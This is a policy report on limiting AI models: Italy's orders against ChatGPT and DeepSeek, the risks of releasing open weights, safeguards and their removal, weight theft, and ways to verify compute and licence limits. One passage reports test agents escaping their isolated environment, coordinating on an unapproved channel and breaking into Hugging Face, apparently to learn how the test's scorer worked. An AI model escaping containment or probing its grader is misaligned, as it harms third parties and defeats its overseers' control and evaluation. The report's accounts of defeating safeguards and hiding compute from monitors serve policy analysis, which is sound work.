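Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had restricted ChatGPT, a hosted service, three years earlier. On March 30, 2023, its president signed an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and its full board ratified the order in April. The Italian news agency AGI reports in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) that a data breach ten days before the order had exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

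The authority also said that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority's final decision, also records that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no filter to check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to people over 13. Most of these problems already existed, so the order was less precautionary than the American one. It was provisional mainly because the authority acted before finishing its investigation.

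The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy. An IP address shows roughly where a person is but not their citizenship, so OpenAI could block Italy without affecting France, whereas Anthropic could not block foreigners without also blocking Americans. How many people outside the targeted group lose access depends largely on which group the order names.

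On April 11 the authority published its conditions for ending the block. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet most of them:

- It had to explain in a clear notice how it used personal data.
- It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data in training.
- It could no longer justify training on personal data by its contract with users, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead.
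- It had to ask Italian users for their age when the service returned, and introduce a proper system of age checks by the end of September.

OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on April 28. The authority handled this stage much better than the US government did, because OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when.

The authority reached its final decision a year and a half later, in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had broken data protection law, fined it €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine while the case continued. A provisional limit on a hosted service can thus end quickly while the legal dispute behind it goes on.

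### What the block did to programmers

The sudden block allowed two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, to measure what people lose when a hosted model becomes unavailable. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to collect the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries.

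Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change over the same days in countries where ChatGPT still worked. If, for example, output fell from 100 to 60 in Italy and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, this method would attribute 30 points of the Italian drop to the block. The other 10 points would presumably have a shared cause, such as the approach of Easter.

An early study of Italy's block on ChatGPT found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That is a surprisingly large drop for the loss of a chatbot that was four months old, and later work by the same researchers makes the figure look less reliable. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as its quantity. Less experienced programmers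 in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither study shows a large, lasting loss for programmers as a whole, and neither covers the translators, students and office workers who also used ChatGPT.

The 2023 paper also examined how people got round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a computer in another country, so a user in Milan can appear to be in Zurich. Tor, a volunteer-run network, hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose Google searches and Tor use had followed a similar course before the block. Afterwards, interest in such tools rose significantly more in Italy than in the weighted mix.

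Searches and Tor connections show that people were trying to get round the block, but not how many of them reached ChatGPT. Some didn't need to hide their location, because a programmer had set up a website called PizzaGPT. It passed Italians' questions to an OpenAI model through the company's programming interface, which was still available after its own app was blocked.

How much these leaks matter depends on the block's purpose. A block that stops nine users in ten is a success if the aim is to protect most people's data or to put pressure on a company. The same block may do almost nothing to keep a hacking tool from a few skilled criminals, because those criminals are the users most likely to have a VPN.

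### The order against DeepSeek

OpenAI had cooperated from the start. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, did not, and the authority issued an order against it. On January 28 the authority had asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

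Italy's data protection authority found the reply from the companies behind DeepSeek completely unsatisfactory and, on January 30, 2025, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. New users could no longer get the app from the official app stores, but people in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false, which suggests that Italians still had access.

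DeepSeek had no Italian office to search and little revenue in Italy to lose, so the authority had much less leverage than it had over OpenAI. Apple and Google do business in Italy and can remove an app there, but they don't control a website. Italy could have ordered internet providers to block the site, and people with a VPN would still have reached it. (DeepSeek also published its model's weights, which no order against the hosted service could affect.)

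### A model without customers

Withdrawing a model from customers doesn't confine it if the company keeps using it. The Hugging Face break-in, which lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on an unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. By comparison, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in less than five hours. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its test just as fast, but it first had to discover that something had gone wrong.

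On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

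A model that has not been released is not necessarily contained. In this case, a ban on release, a cap on users or a filter on customers' requests would have been useless, because the model had no customers. Withheld models may even be more dangerous than released ones during tests, because developers often remove the safeguards to find out what a model can do.

The incident doesn't show how often isolation fails, because AI companies run a great many tests and outsiders hear mainly about the ones that go wrong. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and its protection depended entirely on how good OpenAI's barriers were and how closely someone was watching them.

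The June order against Mythos 5 left the same gap. It applied only to foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept using the model for the company's own work.

### Which kinds of confinement worked

Total withdrawal worked best. Anthropic removed Fable 5, a public model, from every user within hours, and there is no sign that ordinary users kept access. But withdrawal doesn't undo what people have already done with a model. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between June 9 and June 12 still knew about the flaw afterwards.

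Limits on who may use a model are less secure. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had restricted to about 50 organisations, with the help of information from a data breach. A company can cut off such access once it notices, but an intruder may have learned something by then. Limits by country are useful when the provider cooperates and it doesn't matter if a few determined users get around them. Filters on particular functions preserve most of a model's benefits, but they raise some false alarms and occasionally miss something they should block.

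The barrier around a model under test was the weakest in these cases, although many people would have expected it to be the strongest. Providers have good reason to control customers' access, because they charge for it and can count it, but they have had less practice controlling what their own agents can reach.

A regulator would be wise to arrange for partial shutdowns before it needs them. As a condition of releasing a highly capable model, it could require the provider to demonstrate that it can disable a single function, or cut off a group of customers or a whole country, within a few hours, including through cloud resellers. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a procedure before June 9, officials could have asked for only Fable 5's cybersecurity functions to be turned off, and customers could have kept using the model to write, translate and code.

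Customers need a fallback as well. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, advises companies to include the sudden loss of an AI model in their emergency plans. The hospital might keep an older model ready and have a few clerks still write discharge letters themselves. A regulator who found a dangerous fault in the new model could then switch it off without closing the ward.

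## Whether released model weights can be contained

Nobody outside a hospital can switch off the hospital's own copy of an open-weight model, which protects it from a sudden shutdown. For the same reason, no developer or regulator can recall the model. How much this matters depends mainly on what the released model adds to the tools people already have.

### Why weights persist

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on November 4, 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, estimates their size at 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes compressed. The compressed file takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second and fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk. Anyone who downloads it can then store it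 offline, train the model further or run it without telling anyone.

The developer can no longer withdraw such a copy, repair it or see how people use it. Suppose the letter-writing model is open-weight and 200 hospitals have installed it when the company finds the fault that misstates the dose in one letter out of 1,000. The company can publish a corrected version, but each hospital has to install it. If 20 hospitals never do, their copies will misstate about 1,000 doses a year, and the company may not know which hospitals they are. Hospitals want the repair, but a criminal who uses a model to break into computers will keep the old copy if the new one has better safeguards.

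The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, misuse classifiers and bans on individual users all depend on controlling access. They don't restrict someone who has a private copy of the model. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and copies of the model keep that training, but AISI says that people with the weights can often remove it easily. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, reports a pilot test that found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that people had modified to remove them.

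The best-known early case is the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Within days, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and a group at Stanford University had cheaply trained the same version to follow instructions. The Stanford group soon closed its public demonstration, partly over safety concerns, but other people still had LLaMA's weights and the group's published method.

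When many approved people have a model's weights, containment can easily fail because one leak is enough. If each of 500 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. However, no known disaster followed the LLaMA leak, and Meta deliberately published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023. The leak shows that weights are hard to take back, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous it is to release them.

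### The open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models on some measures. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. But IT之家 reports that it ranked 13th among all models in Agent Arena, which is based on how well models complete tasks for real users.

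Other developers released strong open models in the same weeks. Hu Dingkun's commentary *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”* (2026), written for a Chinese state newspaper, lists Le Chonk from the French company Mistral, Hunyuan 4 from Tencent and Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines. It also notes that Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on reasoning produced by an earlier Kimi model. So even if someone could delete every copy of that Kimi model, some of what it had learned would remain in another company's model.

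People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. The newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. It also reports that about 70% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Qwen.

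Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one company's software may fetch the same file thousands of times. They also vary widely between models. The US government's CAISI found that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1. The totals show that nobody could collect all the copies of a popular model, but a less popular one might have far fewer.

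### Release as the last chance to act

Supporters of precaution argue that a regulator has to decide before weights are published, because it has no decision left to make afterwards. AISI says that openly releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". For the same reason, a staged release protects people less with open weights than with a hosted service.

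Suppose a released model leads to 100 serious break-ins in its first year, and the number halves every year as criminals move to newer tools, for an eventual total of 200. If the model were instead a hosted service that its provider withdrew after a month, the total would be about 8. On these figures, the same fault does about 25 times as much damage in the open-weight model, even though its use declines quickly.

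A model may also become more dangerous after its release, because people find better ways to train it and connect it to better tools. A test before release can show only what the testers could get the model to do at the time. If they underestimate a hosted model, its provider can add a safeguard later.

These are good reasons to require more evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one, but they don't justify withholding every set of weights. Releasing a small model that sorts photos is as irreversible as releasing one that can attack a power station, but nobody needs to recall the photo sorter.

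### The marginal-risk reply

The calculation of 200 break-ins leaves out what criminals would have done without the model. The marginal risk of the release is the number of additional break-ins it causes. If another developer would have released an equally capable model six months later, most of the break-ins after that date would have happened anyway, and the release would be responsible for only about the first six months of break-ins, or roughly 50 to 60. If an equally capable model was already available, the number could be close to zero.

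The US government relied on this reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report compared restricting the weights, monitoring them while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it counted only the risks that open weights add, not the risks of AI in general.

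NTIA chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", mainly because evidence was lacking. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA also admitted that its report offered relatively little insight into future models.

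Regulators can't withdraw a released model after they observe harm from it. Monitoring can still work if they watch closed models, which usually reach new abilities first. If a closed model breaks into a simulated company network, regulators have some months to decide what to do about the open models that will soon be able to do the same.

The case for monitoring also rested on the benefits of openness. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its own forms, and an order like the one against Fable 5 would not interrupt its work. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which AISI says some safety research requires. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to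 help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues from this that open systems can stop millions of attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face employs engineers who could use an AI model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

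The marginal-risk argument can let danger accumulate when many developers use it in turn. If each new release is only 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, each one looks acceptable, yet after 15 releases the danger has doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). Each developer can also argue that a rival would soon have released something similar. A regulator should therefore compare a new model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2024, as well as with the most dangerous model already available.

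### What has changed since 2024

NTIA (2024) limited its advice to "currently available systems", which were much weaker than later models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. No open model had matched them by then, but what happens when one does is now a near-term question.

The comparison with closed models has also become less reassuring. A closed model may have the same hacking ability as an open one while its provider blocks most attempts to use that ability. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, it was well behind the leading American models on hacking tasks, but its safeguards didn't block those tasks. The fair comparison is therefore between the open model and the closed model that the public can use, with its filters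 on.

In 2024 Meta, an American company that Congress could regulate, was the leading open developer. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that Meta released its first fully closed model in April 2026, and Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open weights. American developers such as Nvidia and Reflection have since released new open models for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. An American ban on releasing powerful weights would still not cover most of the leading open developers.

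Reports in July 2026 suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, objected that a ban would do nothing to prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that nobody can withdraw weights after release, but instead of a ban he wanted both open and closed models to undergo the compulsory tests he had already proposed. He conceded that the tests would be effective only if they were global, so the Chinese government would have to agree to them.

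Amodei's company sells closed models and would gain from limits on its open competitors, so his opposition to a ban is more credible than his doubts about openness. His proposal is also a sensible update of NTIA's position, since it bases the decision on a test result. But the current American system does not apply it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open ones so far.

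### How much time a restriction on closed models buys

If open models will soon have the same abilities, withholding a closed model only delays the danger. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind, which several groups have measured.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability score and measures how long ago the best closed model reached the best open model's current score. AISI makes the same comparison for hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer simulations and the networks had no active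 defenders.

Two other estimates mostly fall in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models lag by about 5.7 months in offensive hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a similar lag on public tests but a longer one on private tests, which developers cannot train for.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
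| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months (6–10 months for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | about 5.7 months |
| LessWrong post | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The differences come partly from the choice of tests. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the standard comparisons also run models in simple set-ups, without the software that developers train them to work with. AISI's narrowing gap and Epoch AI's later figure don't establish a trend, because they come from different tests.

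If a regulator withholds a closed model with a new hacking ability on the day it would have gone on sale, and the lag is four to seven months, the restriction keeps the ability from the public for about that long. This estimate rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

It assumes that the lag stays the same. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. If the lag had held at four to seven months, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. If the two set-ups are comparable, that is close to the leading American models' average of 76.2 in the government test of Kimi K3. By November, however, Opus 5.5 had scored 91 and Astra 100.

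The estimate also assumes that open developers don't need the closed model to make progress. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei says distillation helps Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, withholding a closed model would also slow its imitators, and the delay would be longer than seven months. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation explains at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength.

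The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because Fable 5 was on sale for about three days in June and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July. Moonshot may have done some distillation late in training, but that can hardly account for the whole model.

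A restriction on one company gains less time than the full lag if a rival releases an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards next month, and more time if open developers decide not to publish everything they can build.

The delay before an open model arrives helps only if defenders use it. If 200 hospitals need repairs and specialists can finish ten a week, a four-month delay lets them finish about 170, leaving 30 exposed when the open model arrives. A seven-month delay lets them finish all 200. A restriction that also keeps the model from the specialists could waste the delay, which is a reason to give selected defenders access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

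Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Researchers have tried to make open models safe in ways that last after release, and the most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of terms to pick out documents that might concern biological threats, then a small classifier to decide which of those to remove from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

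Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, would therefore face less of an obstacle.

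Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times larger than those models, is an example of filtering in a commercial model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data. On the company's own test, the released model solved 81% of the hardest problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, so the released model failed twice as often but still solved most of them. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming skill. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% when Moonshot ran the same test, and one developer's restraint does little if another releases a more capable model.

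Researchers have also tried to make safeguards that survive modification. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. The resulting model resisted hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) retested this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Sometimes repeating the attack with different random choices was enough. Regulators should therefore give little credit to a safeguard that only its inventors have tested.

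Newer methods confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues trained small models so that text about biology changed only certain weights, then set those weights to zero. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. The technique also worked better than filtering the training data when some documents were mislabeled. Amodei mentions more recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on this kind of modular training. Nobody has yet shown publicly that these methods can withstand a well-funded attacker on a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

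Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured what an attacker could then achieve. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems related to making biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles using code. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

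This experiment applies the marginal-risk argument and gives a regulator something better than a promise that the safeguards will last. But OpenAI judged its own model, although outside experts reviewed the work. The result also covers only the training methods and tools of 2025, while people will keep using the weights for as long as they find them useful.

### Theft as unintended release

A company that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen. Theft would remove the lag described above, because the thief would get the best closed model immediately. The classifiers that block dangerous requests to a hosted model usually run separately from it, so a thief who copied only the model would get it without the classifiers.

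Stolen model weights reach fewer people than openly released ones if the thief keeps them private. A government that stole a model for its own spies would have no reason to share it with criminals. But a thief could also sell or publish the weights, and the LLaMA leak shows that the developer could then do little about it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the supply chain. No single measure covers them all. The highest of the report's five security levels should withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

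The security work that Anthropic announced in November 2026, when it postponed its next model, addresses several of them. Mathur reports that the company had set up highly restricted groups of computers to train and run its most sensitive models, and planned to move more of its research into similar environments. It was also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly written by Claude, which leaves fewer companies through which an attacker could get in. But new software has new flaws, and fewer outsiders will have looked for them.

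Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work, because Amodei has an obvious interest in describing his company as secure and a theft might go unnoticed. But the reason for the measures is sound, and it applies to regulators too. If a government orders a company to withhold a dangerous model but doesn't require it to protect the weights, they may still be easy to steal.

### What people can still control after release

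Most people use open models through companies that host them, and these companies can add filters, keep records or stop offering a model. People's Daily Online reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, processed 119.1 trillion tokens through the platform OpenRouter in one week of November 2026. A government could order the hosting companies in its territory to drop a dangerous model. This would cut off many ordinary users within days, but anyone with a private copy and suitable hardware could still run it.

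Large models need a lot of hardware. Even when compressed, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill the memory of at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Cloud companies that rent out such chips could refuse customers who run a banned model, if they could detect it. Limits on computing work best against large operations, because a criminal needs a data centre to run 10,000 copies of the model but may need only a few rented machines to run one. These limits also become less effective over time, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models from a year earlier or less.

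Licences give the developer some control over businesses. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with it. It could use these agreements to require safeguards from large hosts, but licences have no effect on criminals, who will ignore them.

Websites that distribute weights can remove a model and its modified versions, and the European Commission could order a developer to stop offering it. These measures are most useful in the first hours, before many people have the file, but the people most determined to misuse a model have good reason to download it immediately. A distribution site could instead hold the most capable models for a few weeks while independent testers examined them. This would restrict a model before release, while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

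## Which limits can be verified

Suppose the regulator lets the company offer its letter-writing model to 50 hospitals for six months, provided that the weights stay secret. Somebody other than the company has to check that only 50 hospitals use the model, that it stops running after six months, and that no copy of the weights has left the company. An auditor can check the number of hospitals fairly well from ordinary records. The end date is harder to check, because the company can withdraw the model from the market and keep running it internally. Nobody can completely verify that no copy of the weights has left the company.

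*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that the computing a company or country declares is what it claims to be and checking that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. Inspectors can carry out the first task and still fail at the second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared until 1991, but inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme only after the Gulf War. Proposals for AI often use the agency as a model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through its tools one by one. Most of the methods proposed for AI are also much better at checking declared activity than at finding undeclared activity.

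### Scale

A provider logs its customers' requests because it charges for them. An auditor can count the accounts and tokens in the logs and compare them with invoices, bank payments and the hospitals' own records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of how feasible such methods are, computing providers already collect data on the main things a regulator needs to monitor. But one provider's logs don't cover what a customer does with another provider or on its own machines.

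*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit for American export controls. Twice a year, cloud companies would report how much computing each customer had used, with bills and usage records as evidence. They would calculate it as follows:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Over half a year, 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵ in both the EU AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. At 70% utilisation, the same chips exceed it. An auditor can count the chips and read the dates in a contract, but usually has to rely on the provider's own measurements of utilisation, so that figure needs the closest check.

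An auditor who distrusts the logs can still calculate an upper limit on usage from the hardware. If each of 1,000 chips produces at most 2,000 tokens a second, the total is at most about 173 billion tokens a day (1,000 × 2,000 × 86,400). That is enough for about 3.5 million users at 50,000 tokens each per day, so a company with only these chips can't be serving 100 million such users.

The ceiling depends on assumptions that can go out of date. Software that doubles the chips' speed doubles the number of users they can serve. Even at the original speed, they could serve about 35 million people if each needed only 5,000 tokens a day. A ceiling that is reassuringly low for public use can still be very high for internal use. The same 1,000 chips could keep about 40,000 AI agents writing at 50 tokens a second around the clock, more than 30 times as many as took part in the July test that led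 to the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator who worries about agents should therefore calculate the ceiling in agents rather than customers.

Electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on the company's logs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a data centre's computing from the energy it receives, but warn that this may reveal only large violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection. Identifying AI work specifically would require combining it with other signals, which should be possible in the near term, according to the review.

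*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) works out how much secret work could hide within the uncertainty of such a measurement. Leaving out a smaller allowance for overheads, and treating energy as the only constraint, the formula is:

hidden share of capacity = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly need, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could need. Suppose the declared work uses 60% of capacity, its operations need between 0.9 and 1.1 units of energy, and hidden operations need as little as 0.5. The hidden work could then use up to 24% of capacity. If the verifier re-runs parts of the declared work and narrows the range to between 0.98 and 1.02, the hidden share falls to about 5%, which is still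 equivalent to about 50 chips out of 1,000. More declared work also makes it possible to hide more, so a busy data centre is harder to check than a lightly used one.

Finer measurements might help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether a chip's work can be recognised from the pattern of electric current flowing into it. The researchers recorded a model writing answers in five runs on four days. Their detector wrongly flagged 5 of 850 short stretches of these recordings, each at the very start of a run. But they had also used three of the five runs to set up the detector, so the test was not fully independent.

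The detector was worse at telling types of work apart. Declared work received suspicion scores between 0.39 and 0.68, while undeclared work (training, non-AI work and extra work sharing the chip) scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Because the ranges overlap, a threshold low enough to catch all undeclared work would probably also flag some declared work. The verifier also has to record every declared type of work in advance. That might be realistic for a company that serves only one model, but it is hardly realistic for a research laboratory that tries something new every day.

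### Duration

Anyone with an account can check whether a hosted service has stopped responding. After the six months, the regulator can send requests from test accounts at several hospitals and through a cloud reseller. If the service rejects them all, the company has probably revoked its customers' access, though it may still be using the model internally.

An AI system with an expiring licence stops unless somebody renews the licence. A chip or program checks for a signed licence with an end date and won't run without it. This is safer than a shutdown order because the system also stops if the regulator forgets about it or can't reach the company. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to propose a similar rule in 2027. Operating an advanced chip would require a licence, and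 each chip would have to verify its own licence before connecting.

If owners could reset a chip's clock, they could keep using an expired licence. A licence could instead expire after a set number of operations, which the chip counts itself. For a chip that continuously performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days. Both kinds of licence limit the chip and not the model, so the company could run the hospital's model past its deadline on any chip with a valid licence, unless the licence also specified which models the chip may run.

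A company could in principle prove that a particular machine no longer holds a model, but this would not rule out copies stored elsewhere. It could use the "proof of secure erasure" that the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends enough random data to fill a device's memory, then asks a question that the device can answer only if it has stored all of the data. To pass, the device has to overwrite whatever was there before.

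The best available evidence that a company has shut down a model internally is probably a combination of power metering and inspection. If the chips that used to run the model now draw almost no power, they are not running it at any significant scale. If the chips are now used for other work, power readings are much less useful, and an inspector has to find out what that work is.

### Reach

The usual way to limit a model to certain people is to check each customer's identity when they open an account, as banks do. This check is ready to use and proves who opened the account, but not who is using it. It doesn't always cover nationality, which Anthropic was unable to check in June 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or move it to another country. To prevent this, providers would have to share information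 about the customers they refuse.

Blocking by network address is good enough to keep most Italians off a service, but useless against anyone with a VPN.

A verifier can locate a chip more reliably by timing its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark server" in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the request, the signals have travelled at most 1,000 km in total, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

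A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has stolen its identity key. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or only that the network is busy.

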